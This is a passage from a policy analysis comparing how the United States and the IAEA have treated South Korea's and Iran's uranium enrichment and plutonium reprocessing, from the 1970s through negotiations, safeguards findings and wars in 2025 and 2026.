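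France told Washington that it would not object if South Korea cancelled the contract. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also helped apply pressure, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Park ended the negotiations with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December.

In the same period, Washington failed to stop West Germany from selling Brazil a complete fuel cycle. Brazil did not need American troops to survive, so Washington had much less leverage over it. But the security guarantee restrained South Korea only as long as Park believed in it. According to the CIA report, some weapons-related activity continued in South Korea after 1976, partly because the United States planned to withdraw its remaining infantry division and its nuclear weapons.

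### The experiments disclosed in 2004

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium four years earlier. The agency's inspectors then uncovered or confirmed several other undeclared experiments. The table lists the main ones, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes them.

| Activity | When | Starting material | Product |
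|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979 to 1981 | 700 g of natural uranium oxide powder | A trace at 0.72% uranium-235 |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium, irradiated for 82 days | A solution with under 40 mg of plutonium, by South Korea's estimate |
| Production of uranium metal | 1980s | Uranium from imported phosphate ore and other sources | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal |
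| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal | 200 mg at an average of 10.2%, with a peak of 77% |

The peak enrichment of 77% attracted the most attention. The scientists, at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute in Daejeon, vaporised uranium metal and shone lasers tuned to a colour that uranium-235 absorbs and uranium-238 mostly does not. The uranium-235 atoms lost an electron, and charged plates collected them. A single pass can enrich a tiny sample far more than a centrifuge can, so a high peak is weaker evidence of the scientists' aim than it would be at a centrifuge plant, where operators have to work up to 77% through many stages. David Albright, an American specialist on nuclear programmes, nevertheless concluded that somebody had wanted the ability to make weapons.

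The amounts were tiny. The enriched uranium contained about 20 mg of uranium-235, less than a millionth of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. The fuel in the 1982 experiment contained about 0.7 g of plutonium, roughly 1/11,000 of the 8 kg significant quantity. But that plutonium was about 98% plutonium-239, purer than weapon designers need.

South Korea's behaviour before August 2004 is harder to excuse. In 1997 inspectors' samples from a research reactor site in Seoul contained two particles of uranium with plutonium. The IAEA raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to separating any plutonium until March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding. Its records were also false. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the small fuel assembly as being in the reactor core, although scientists had already removed and dissolved it. In 1983 the government reported it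 as a discarded, unirradiated assembly.

South Korea twice refused to let the IAEA visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but barred them from taking environmental samples, and it still claimed that the laser work involved no nuclear material. The government said it had learned of the enrichment only that June. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* supports the account that rogue scientists were responsible, and traces the experiment to work on separating gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. But the president of the South Korean institute where they worked had authorised the experiments, and about 14 of its scientists took part.

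### Why the Board made no non-compliance finding

The IAEA's statute requires its Board of Governors to report a state to the UN Security Council if the Board finds it in non-compliance. On 26 November 2004 the Board ended its discussion of South Korea without referring the country to the Council. The Board's chair called South Korea's failure to report the experiments a "serious concern", but added that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). South Korea had also corrected its reports, cooperated actively and brought an Additional Protocol into force that February.

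Critics compared this with the Board's handling of Iran, which had also hidden enrichment and plutonium work. In a 2009 Global Issues article, *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard*, the journalist Gareth Porter points out that South Korea had enriched uranium to a much higher level than Iran had at that time. Iran had used 8 kg of natural uranium in similar laser experiments, while South Korea had used 3.5 kg. Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department in 2004, later made the more legal argument that South Korea's failures amounted to non-compliance, and that by not saying so the Board had set a precedent that weakened its case against others.

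Defenders of the Board usually cite scale, duration and cooperation. They are right about scale. Iran was building a plant at Natanz for tens of thousands of centrifuges, while South Korea's work never left the laboratory. Duration is a much weaker defence, because the IAEA dated South Korea's reporting failures from 1982 to 2000, and those 18 years are as long as Iran concealed its enrichment programme. The difference is that Iran's work formed a growing programme, while South Korea's consisted of scattered experiments. As for cooperation, South Korea's was good only after it had made its declaration.

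Even the strongest of these points concerns how dangerous South Korea's breach was, and therefore the penalty, not whether a breach took place. In March 2004 the Board had found Libya in non-compliance, praised its cooperation, and reported it to the Security Council for information only. The Board could have treated South Korea the same way. That makes Goldschmidt's criticism persuasive, although the Board was not quick to condemn Iran either, finding it in non-compliance only in September 2005.

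American policy may have influenced the outcome. Citing the *Washington Post*, Porter writes that some American officials were ready to send South Korea's case to the Security Council as a precedent for Iran. That reason disappeared when Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany in mid-November to suspend enrichment. Secretary of State Colin Powell then told the South Koreans that Washington would accept their explanation. Porter is an advocate for one side, and he says too little about the difference in scale between the two cases. If his account is right, though, some American officials were willing to make an example of an ally to strengthen the case against an adversary.

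### What pyroprocessing does

South Korea's present argument for reprocessing is mainly about waste. The government expects the storage pool at the Hanbit power station to fill up around 2030, with others following within a few years, and the country has no permanent repository. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has long proposed pyroprocessing as the answer. The process has five main steps:

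1. Operators chop up the spent fuel, strip off its metal cladding and heat it, which drives off some of the radioactive gases.
2. They put the remaining oxide in molten lithium chloride at about 650°C and pass a current through it. The oxygen leaves and the fuel becomes metal. This step is called electroreduction.
3. They move the metal to another bath of molten salt. A second current deposits fairly pure uranium on a solid electrode, while plutonium stays dissolved in the salt.
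4. They collect the plutonium on an electrode of liquid cadmium, together with neptunium, americium, curium and some uranium.
5. They boil off the cadmium and cast the mixed metal into fuel for a fast reactor, which burns it. The salt, with most of the other radioactive products, becomes waste.

The institute calculates that this could shrink an underground repository to about a hundredth of the area, because the fast reactors would destroy the elements that give off heat for thousands of years. But the reduction depends on fast reactors, and South Korea has none. Japan planned for them too and ended up with plutonium it could not use. Pyroprocessing also would not be ready in time to relieve the storage pools that fill up in the 2030s, whereas dry casks could be.

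Supporters say pyroprocessing resists proliferation because it never isolates plutonium. Critics reply that a state could remove the elements mixed with the plutonium through further chemical work, and that the mixture is far less radioactive than spent fuel and so easier to handle. George W. Bush's administration sided with the critics. It classed pyroprocessing as reprocessing because technical changes could readily adapt it to make plutonium for weapons, according to *What the New U.S.–South Korea Civil Nuclear Cooperation Agreement Means* (Kim and Hibbs, 2015).

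Inspectors would also find it hard to verify the amount of plutonium. Rokkasho is planned to yield about 8 kg of plutonium per tonne of spent fuel. At that rate, a plant that treated 100 tonnes a year would handle about 800 kg, and a measurement error of 1% would equal 8 kg, or one significant quantity, every year. The error could well be larger, because inspectors have less experience with molten salt than with the acid solutions in ordinary plants, and plutonium spreads less evenly through the salt.

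In 2011 the United States and South Korea began a ten-year joint study of whether pyroprocessing works, whether it could run on an industrial scale, and how it would affect proliferation. The governments kept the final 2021 report confidential. A panel that reviewed it for South Korea's science ministry recommended further research, which is much weaker than a joint finding that the technology is ready or safe to spread. In October 2026 an American official cited the joint studies as a basis for cooperation but said there were still "a lot of issues" to work through, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

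### What the 2015 agreement permits

The nuclear agreements South Korea signed with the United States in the 1970s gave it no way to pursue enrichment or reprocessing. When the two governments negotiated a replacement, Seoul wanted advance consent like Japan's but got a procedure for requesting consent instead.

| Activity | Position under the 2015 agreement |
|---|---|
| Electroreduction, the early stage of pyroprocessing | South Korea may do it as research |
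| Full pyroprocessing or other reprocessing | Needs American consent, which a joint commission considers |
| Enrichment of uranium covered by the agreement | Below 20% only, after a joint decision and written approval |
| Reprocessing of South Korean fuel in Europe | Possible, but the plutonium may return as fuel only with American consent |
| Any military use, including submarine fuel | Forbidden for material covered by the agreement |

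The agreement runs for twenty years, with a possible extension to 2040. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* explains that the agreement restricts only what South Korea does with American-supplied material and technology, although news reports often call it a ban. In theory, South Korea could build an enrichment plant with equipment and uranium from elsewhere. It has not tried because it is concerned about the alliance, according to The Korea Daily's *South Korea seeks new nuclear deal with U.S* (2025). The commission meant to consider its requests had not met since 2018.

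The commercial argument for enrichment is stronger than the one for pyroprocessing. More than 30% of South Korea's imported fuel comes from Russia, which has become a less attractive supplier since it invaded Ukraine. But a plant that made commercial sense would be large. If South Korean reactors need as much enrichment for their size as Brazil's do, the country uses nearly 3 million SWU a year. A plant that met a tenth of that would have more than five times the capacity of Brazil's Resende plant, and could produce about 50 significant quantities of weapon-grade uranium a year instead of reactor fuel.

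### Why Japan and not South Korea

Kim and Hibbs report that American officials gave three reasons for treating Japan differently. Japan had been reprocessing since 1977, it had a good non-proliferation record, and it did not border North Korea.

The first reason is an accident of timing. American policy lets countries that already have these plants keep them if they behave well, but doesn't let other countries start. This limits the number of plants, but it also rewards states that began before anyone stopped them. Washington prevented South Korea from buying a plant in 1976 and has since been able to refuse it one because it doesn't already have one.

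The point about past conduct is fairer, since Japan's lapses concerned plutonium in declared plants, whereas South Korea had run a weapons programme and later enriched uranium without declaring it. But if that were decisive, it would count against Brazil as well. South Korea's border with North Korea may matter more, because facing a hostile nuclear power gives it an obvious motive to build its own bomb, which Brazil lacks. In 1992 the two Koreas also promised each other not to possess reprocessing or enrichment plants. North Korea broke that promise long ago, but American officials could still hope to hold it to the terms, and a South Korean plant would make that even harder.

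In 2015 Kim and Hibbs thought Washington feared that other governments would ask for whatever Seoul received, not that South Korea would build a bomb. South Korean politics have since made a bomb a more serious concern. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol suggested that the country might need nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. In December 2024, while Yoon was being impeached for declaring martial law, the US Energy Department put South Korea on its list of "sensitive" countries. Seoul attributed this to security problems at American laboratories rather than to the weapons debate.

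Yoon is no longer president, and his successor, Lee Jae Myung, does not advocate nuclear weapons, but about seven in ten South Koreans tell pollsters that the country should have its own. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*, Jun Bong-geun, president of the Korean Nuclear Policy Society, calls this public support a bigger obstacle than American reluctance, because it suggests that South Korea could change course at any moment. The polls probably overstate the danger, since support tends to fall when the question mentions sanctions or the loss of American protection. But a fuel plant would outlast several presidents, so Washington has to consider what a future government might do with it as well as what Lee intends.

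Some Koreans suspect a commercial motive. Chung Bum-jin, a professor of nuclear engineering, told the newspaper that Washington does not want to help a potential rival catch up. South Korea already exports reactors, and making its own fuel would make it a stronger competitor. A commercial motive may explain part of Washington's resistance today, but not its refusal in the 1970s, when South Korea was a customer with almost no nuclear industry of its own.

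### A promise and a stalled negotiation

American policy appeared to change in late 2025. President Donald Trump met Lee in South Korea on 29 October, and in a joint fact sheet published on 13 November the United States supported "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The fact sheet did not endorse a specific plant, and it kept everything within the existing agreement and American law. Davenport reported that North Korea's state news agency accused Washington of helping the South become a "quasi-nuclear weapons state".

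The submarines complicated the civilian request. On 26 May 2026 South Korea's defence ministry published a plan to fuel them with low-enriched uranium produced at home, according to *South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines* (Davenport, 2026). At the first talks with the United States, held in Seoul on 2 and 3 June, South Korea's foreign ministry said it wanted enrichment and reprocessing "purely for civilian and commercial purposes" and that submarine fuel would need a separate agreement, The Straits Times reported in *US, South Korea discuss nuclear cooperation in security talks*. The distinction is legally sound but less convincing technically, because a domestic fuel supply would need an enrichment plant of some kind, and centrifuges that make fuel for power stations could also make it for submarines.

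The American negotiator, Allison Hooker, called the June talks a success, and the two sides planned to meet again in Washington in July, but they never set a date. The South Korean news agency Newspim reported that month that the American team was also handling negotiations to end the war with Iran and had little time for talks with Seoul. Another obstacle was a dispute over Coupang, an online retailer listed in New York. South Korean regulators had fined it, and many in Congress saw the fine as discrimination against an American company. The dispute had already helped delay the first round of talks by almost six months.

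Seoul tried a more commercial argument, presenting South Korea as a supplier rather than asking for equal treatment with Japan. In July Kim Ji-hoon, deputy head of its negotiating task force, wrote that South Korean enrichment could help supply advanced American reactors, many of which need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. The United States expects to need more than 40 t of this fuel by 2030 and had made only about 1 t by mid-2025 (권, 2026, *한국에 맡기면 美도 이득입니다”…‘우라늄 농축’ 50년 장벽 흔들리나*). But supplying it would also carry a proliferation risk, because uranium enriched to nearly 20%, like Brazil's planned submarine fuel, is a short step from weapon grade.

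By September the fuel cycle had become part of the trade dispute. 김 (2026), in *272조 대미 투자, 막판에 발목 잡은 '원전'...한미 협상 왜 늦어지나*, reported that disagreements over reactor designs and a pyroprocessing project were delaying an agreement on $200 billion of South Korean investment in the United States. After Lee and Trump met briefly in New York that month, Seoul said they had discussed enrichment and reprocessing, while the White House emphasised shipbuilding, according to The Korea Times' *Lee, Trump discussed shipbuilding in brief New York meeting* (2026). South Korea also told the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations on safeguards for submarine fuel. The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026) reported that a senior presidential official confirmed on 30 October that the talks with Washington were still on hold.

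In March the unification minister, Chung Dong-young, publicly named Kusong as the site of a North Korean enrichment plant, and Washington responded by restricting the intelligence it shared with Seoul. The Korea Times' *Lee's new security team faces strains with US, tensions with North Korea* (2026) cites a senior official who blamed these restrictions, along with delays in South Korean investment, for slowing the security talks. On 23 November Lee replaced Chung and nominated a foreign minister with long experience with Washington.

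The talks had still made no progress by 4 December, but South Korea's ambassador in Washington, Kang Kyung-wha, hoped a meeting between Lee and Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December would restart them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Washington's response to Cabinet reshuffle restrained but positive, Seoul’s U.S. envoy says* also quotes a senior South Korean official who expects Democrats to be harder to persuade than Republicans. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and any revised agreement must undergo a 90-day review there.

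## Why is Iran's enrichment read as a step towards weapons?

Like South Korea, Iran was an American partner whose interest in plutonium worried Washington in 1975. Its ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was a close ally with oil money to spend on a large nuclear industry. American officials wanted to sell him reactors, and some suspected he would one day want a bomb. Iran has belonged to the NPT since 1970, so comparing American policy before and after the 1979 revolution shows how much a change in relations matters when the country and the treaty stay the same.

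### What Washington offered the Shah

Under Presidents Ford and Carter, the United States negotiated to sell Iran eight power reactors. Documents obtained by the National Security Archive (2009) show that Ford's administration also encouraged Bechtel, an American engineering company, to seek hundreds of millions of dollars from the Shah for an enrichment plant in the United States, which would have given Iran a claim on the plant's output. In April 1975, *National Security Decision Memorandum 292* (Office of the Historian) set out terms that would also have let Iran make American uranium into reactor fuel and pass some of it on to approved countries.

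Washington was much more cautious about plutonium. It first proposed that Iran would need American approval to reprocess American-supplied fuel, and that sharing a plant with several countries would help Iran get that approval. As a fallback, Washington would accept a plant in Iran if the foreign supplier of the technology took an active part in it. The Office of the Historian's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Working Group* acknowledged that this demand was harsher than the terms for most other countries, including some outside the NPT, though softer than those for Israel and Egypt. The usual terms, which Japan had received in 1968, required only that both governments agree on the safeguards. Washington therefore asked more of the Shah than of Japan, although both were allies.

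The Shah complained that the Americans wanted things "that the French or Germans would never dream of doing". In 1976 Ford's officials proposed instead that the United States have the option to buy back Iran's spent fuel. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger intended to use that option every time, so Iran would have a right to reprocess that it could never exercise. Carter's draft agreement of May 1978 barred Iran from reprocessing or enriching American-supplied uranium unless both sides agreed (Byrne and Burr, *Iran's Nuclear Program*, 2015). The two governments had settled their differences by that summer, but the revolution came before they could sign.

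Many of the suspicions now directed at the Islamic Republic were already present under the Shah. In June 1974, a month after India's nuclear test, a journalist asked him whether Iran would have nuclear weapons, and he reportedly answered "without any doubt, and sooner than one would think". His officials denied it. Later that year, CIA analysts predicted that Iran would build weapons in the 1980s if the Shah was still alive, the necessary plants existed and other countries had gone ahead with weapons of their own. The Pentagon noted that the reactors could produce plutonium for hundreds of weapons. State Department officials worried that an "aggressive successor" to the Shah might want a bomb to complete Iran's military dominance of the region.

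In 2005, Kissinger told the Washington Post that he did not think proliferation had come up in dealings with the Shah's Iran. "They were an allied country, and this was a commercial transaction," he said. His own files show that it came up constantly. Because Iran was an ally, the Shah got an offer of reactors and a possible route to a reprocessing plant, but American officials still did not trust him with plutonium. People who accuse Washington of giving the Shah what it denies his successors are therefore only half right.

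### After the revolution

The new Islamic Republic was hostile to the United States, and in November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy and took its staff hostage. The government at first cancelled most of the Shah's nuclear programme. It revived the work in the mid-1980s, during a war with Iraq, which used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and bombed the unfinished power station at Bushehr. In 1987 Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network.

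Washington now opposed even ordinary power reactors for Iran. It discouraged German, Argentine and Chinese companies from supplying nuclear equipment, and objected when Russia agreed in 1995 to finish Bushehr. American policy had hardened years before the outside world learned of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Hostility explains that change better than any evidence about the programme published by then. The evidence that came out after 2002 was much stronger, and would have troubled a neutral observer too.

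### What inspectors found

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed that Iran was building a large enrichment plant at Natanz. Building it in secret did not breach the safeguards rules then in force for Iran, which did not require it to submit the design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran had, however, broken the rules by not declaring other nuclear work. It had imported 1.8 t of natural uranium from China in 1991, tested centrifuges with uranium gas at a workshop in Tehran, enriched small amounts of uranium with lasers, and separated a little plutonium. Iranian officials first denied testing the centrifuges with uranium, and changed their account after inspectors took samples.

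A second hidden plant damaged Iran's credibility further. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about an enrichment site inside a mountain at Fordow, days before the American, British and French leaders revealed it. Iran had agreed in 2003 to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but in 2007 it said it was returning to an older rule that allowed later notice. The IAEA replied that Iran could not do this on its own. Fordow's secrecy was much better evidence of a weapons purpose than its size. American officials argued that the plant, designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, was too small to fuel a power reactor, but Brazil's plant at Resende is also too small.

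If a state that enriches uranium in secret has also worked on a nuclear device, that work suggests the uranium is meant for weapons. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran had done coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, including studies of detonators, explosives and computer models of a weapon. Some work continued afterwards without the same coordination, but the agency found no credible sign of any after 2009. It also judged that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills.

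Much of the evidence for this came from foreign intelligence services, and Iran called it forged. It is reasonable to be cautious about such evidence, particularly the files that Israeli agents took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. But inspectors also interviewed people, checked procurement records and took their own samples, which provided physical evidence that does not depend on trusting Israel. At Turquzabad, a site near Tehran that Israel named publicly in 2018, they found particles of processed natural uranium where Iran had declared no nuclear material.

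The IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement in September 2005. It had made no such finding the year before over South Korea's smaller breaches. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions when it did not. The Board made a second non-compliance finding on 12 June 2025 because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency linked to an organised programme that ended in the early 2000s. Neither finding was about enrichment to 60%. That work exceeded the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal, but it did not breach the safeguards agreement because Iran had declared it and inspectors were monitoring it.

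Almost nobody needs uranium enriched to 60%. Iran said it would use some to produce medical isotopes, and in 2022 it turned about 2 kg into targets for that purpose. By June 2025, its stock was about 200 times that amount. Iranian officials have also mentioned naval reactors, but Iran has never built one.

The table compares the different kinds of evidence with the records of Japan and Brazil.

| Evidence about Iran | Closest counterpart in Japan | Closest counterpart in Brazil |
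|---|---|---|
| Hidden enrichment sites and undeclared work with uranium | None found | A secret programme before Brazil accepted comprehensive safeguards |
| Organised work on a weapon before the end of 2003 | Wartime projects, then secret policy studies around 1970 | A test shaft and reported device designs by 1990 |
| Findings of non-compliance in 2005 and 2025 | None | None |
| Uranium at 60% with very little civilian use | Plutonium with a stated but long-delayed use | Small amounts of uranium reported at 20% in 1989 |
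| Unexplained uranium at undeclared sites | Accounting gaps inside declared plants | None known |

Unlike Iran, neither country has been found non-compliant, left uranium at undeclared sites unexplained, or produced uranium enriched to 60%. Brazil's history of weapons work and concealment is uncomfortably similar to Iran's. But Brazil was not under comprehensive safeguards at the time, while Iran had been since 1974. Iran also delayed answering investigators' questions about its past work while its enrichment grew.

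### What the 2015 deal counted as a need

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran could continue enriching uranium, but it accepted limits "consistent with practical needs" in return for relief from sanctions. The agreement was a rare attempt to write down how much enrichment capacity is enough.

The two sides had started far apart. In 2014 Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said the country would eventually need 190,000 SWU a year. His negotiators wanted Iran to be able to fuel its reactor at Bushehr, which produces about 1,000 megawatts, once the Russian supply contract ended. The Americans answered that Russia was already supplying the fuel and could continue. By their standard, Iran had a practical need for enrichment only if it could not buy the fuel abroad, and Brazil's plant would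 not meet that standard either.

Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed before the agreement, which limited it to 5,060 working first-generation centrifuges at Natanz for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67%, keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, or enrich any uranium at Fordow. It shipped some 11 t of low-enriched uranium to Russia. Foreign suppliers would provide fuel for the Tehran Research Reactor.

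A first-generation centrifuge produces roughly 0.85 SWU a year, so the permitted machines could produce about 4,300 SWU a year. If Bushehr needs as much enrichment for its size as Brazil's Angra 1, it uses about 117,000 SWU a year, and Iran's plant could have supplied less than 4% of that. Producing one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium, roughly enough for one weapon, takes about 5,360 SWU from natural uranium. The permitted stock of enriched uranium already represented some 940 SWU, leaving about 4,400, or roughly a year's output.

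American negotiators wanted to keep Iran at least twelve months from having enough material for one bomb, so that inspectors could detect a dash for a bomb and governments could respond. They therefore based the limit on centrifuges on the time needed to stop a weapon, though describing it in terms of Iran's practical needs made it easier for both sides to accept. Basing the limit on time was probably sensible, since a plant sized to fuel Bushehr could have produced about 22 significant quantities a year. But it postponed the argument over how much enrichment Iran needed until the limits expired.

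The deal also gave the IAEA daily access to Natanz and online monitoring of enrichment, and Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol. Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the main limits. President Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that they did not cover missiles or Iran's regional allies.

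### Iran's case

Since the 1970s, Iranian governments have defended enrichment by arguing that Article IV of the NPT gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and that other states cannot withdraw that right just because they dislike a member's government. The Shah's atomic energy chief said in 1977 that no country had a right to dictate nuclear policy to another. Both the Shah and the Islamic Republic have also said that Iran needs nuclear power because its oil will run out. This continuity makes it hard to dismiss the argument as an excuse invented by the Islamic Republic, but it also fits with two very different governments wanting the option of a bomb.

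However, the right to enrich depends on complying with the treaty, and Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. A state could reasonably argue that a breach calls for stricter inspection rather than a permanent loss of rights, and the 2015 deal largely took that approach.

Iran's complaint about foreign suppliers is better founded than its critics usually admit. In the 1970s the Shah lent about $1 billion towards Eurodif, an enrichment plant in France, and acquired a 10% share of it. After the revolution Iran never received enriched uranium from the plant. West German builders abandoned the Bushehr nuclear power plant, and the United States, which had given Iran the Tehran Research Reactor and weapon-grade fuel for it, stopped supplying the reactor. Argentina later supplied replacement fuel enriched to 20%. When that began to run out, Brazil and Turkey agreed with Iran in May 2010 on a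 swap in which Iran would send 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in exchange for new reactor fuel. The United States rejected the swap, mainly because Iran's stock had grown and Iran meant to continue enriching to 20%. The Security Council approved more sanctions the next month.

This history gives Iran a motive to make its own fuel, similar to Brazilian planners' desire for independence at Resende. That motive can explain enrichment to 3 to 5%, and even to 20% for the research reactor, but not 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%.

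Iran's best explanation for this enrichment is that it was a way of bargaining. After the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal, Iran stayed within the deal's main limits for a year while it waited for European governments to make up for the lost trade. It then broke those limits in steps, most of which followed some action against Iran.

| When | What had happened | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
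| July 2019 | The United States had ended the exemptions that let some countries buy Iranian oil | Passed 300 kg and 3.67% |
| January 2021 | Assassins had killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the earlier weapons work | Began enriching to 20% at Fordow |
| February 2021 | American sanctions remained in place | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| April 2021 | An explosion cut the power at Natanz | Began enriching to 60% |
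| December 2024 | The IAEA's Board had censured Iran | Sharply increased 60% production at Fordow |

Iran presented these steps as reversible, and in November 2024 it offered to stop adding to its stock of uranium enriched to 60%, then about 182 kg. European governments thought the offer too little and too late, and the Board censured Iran anyway. By June 2025 the stock had more than doubled. The Jewish Press' *Debunking Iran’s Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026), an editorial hostile to Iran, reports foreign minister Abbas Araghchi's claim that the American withdrawal "dealt a profound blow to trust".

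The order of events supports the bargaining explanation. A government trying to build a bomb quickly would hardly have announced each step, enriched under inspection, or stayed at 60% for four years without going on to 90%. But this offers other governments little comfort, because bargaining and keeping a weapons option look nearly the same from outside. The stock worked as leverage only because those governments feared Iran might turn it into weapons, so anything that made it a better bargaining chip also made it a better hedge. Iran could also keep the weapons option if the bargaining failed.

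### Had Iran decided to build a weapon?

American intelligence agencies have answered this question more carefully than many American politicians. In 2007 they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons programme in the autumn of 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. They added that Iran was at least keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons.

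In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. She also said that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons, and that a taboo in Iran on discussing such weapons in public was weakening. After Israel attacked in June, Trump said he did not care what she had said and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to finish the assembly.

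These statements can all be true, because being able to make a weapon soon is different from having decided to make one. The public evidence strongly suggests that Iran wanted to be able to build a bomb quickly, but gives much weaker support to the claim that it was building one in 2025. Israel said it had new intelligence about work on weapon components, but outsiders could not check it. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said during the fighting that it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

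How reassuring that distinction is depends on how quickly other states would detect a decision to build a weapon. Iran already had uranium enriched to 60%, so if its leaders had decided to build one, they would have needed only a short period of further enrichment, perhaps at a small hidden plant. Israel, which regards an Iranian bomb as a threat to its existence, was unwilling to rely on such short warning. Those who were willing to rely on it saw the same evidence as a reason for more inspection and negotiation.

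### From a finding to a second war

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the IAEA Board found it in non-compliance. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning and the visit never took place, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States attacked Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The fighting lasted twelve days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants.

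Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, then let inspectors return to some sites. By November, inspections had resumed at many facilities that the attacks had not affected (IAEA, 2025). By then, Britain, France and Germany had also used a clause in the 2015 arrangements to bring back the older UN sanctions. Those three countries and the United States say in a joint statement that this restored six Security Council resolutions, including the demand that Iran suspend enrichment (Iran Watch, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2025). Russia, China and Iran deny that the step was valid. Russia's delegation also told the IAEA Board in November that it saw nothing in the agency's report to justify another resolution (Iran Watch, *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2025).

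A second war began on 28 February 2026. The opening American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei, the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported, and later ones hit nuclear sites again. Intense fighting died down in April, but exchanges of fire continued into November. American intelligence had treated Khamenei's authorisation as the missing step before a weapons programme, and he had publicly called nuclear weapons forbidden by Islam. However much his restraint had mattered, after his death outsiders had to judge new leaders who had another reason to want a deterrent.

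On 9 September the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Niger opposed it. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the referral acted on the June 2025 finding about old uranium traces, which the Board had put off reporting three times. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the co-sponsors included Japan, which holds far more weapon-usable material than Iran, and Argentina, which inspects Brazil's plants.

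Few observers expected the resolution to achieve much, because Russia and China can veto Security Council action. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that Grossi told the Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to give inspectors access. Iran still did not open the bombed sites.

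### What nobody can now check

Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. Their counts, seals and cameras gave the agency what it calls continuity of knowledge, which lets inspectors build on the last count instead of starting again. In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it had lost this continuity for Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. It was therefore "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which does not mean that it found diversion.

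The Business Times reported that inspectors do not know the location or condition of the uranium enriched to 60%, or of 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels. They had visited Bushehr twice in three months but had received no information about the status of any other declared facility. They also do not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It may be in a tunnel network that the United States and Israel bombed, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location was still unknown.

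The remaining evidence is indirect. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg of the 60% uranium is still at one site. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, Grossi described a "widespread impression" in June 2026 that the stock had stayed near Isfahan. In October he said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. This is only mildly reassuring, because rubble and lorries are far easier to spot by satellite than containers in a tunnel, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium would not need many containers.

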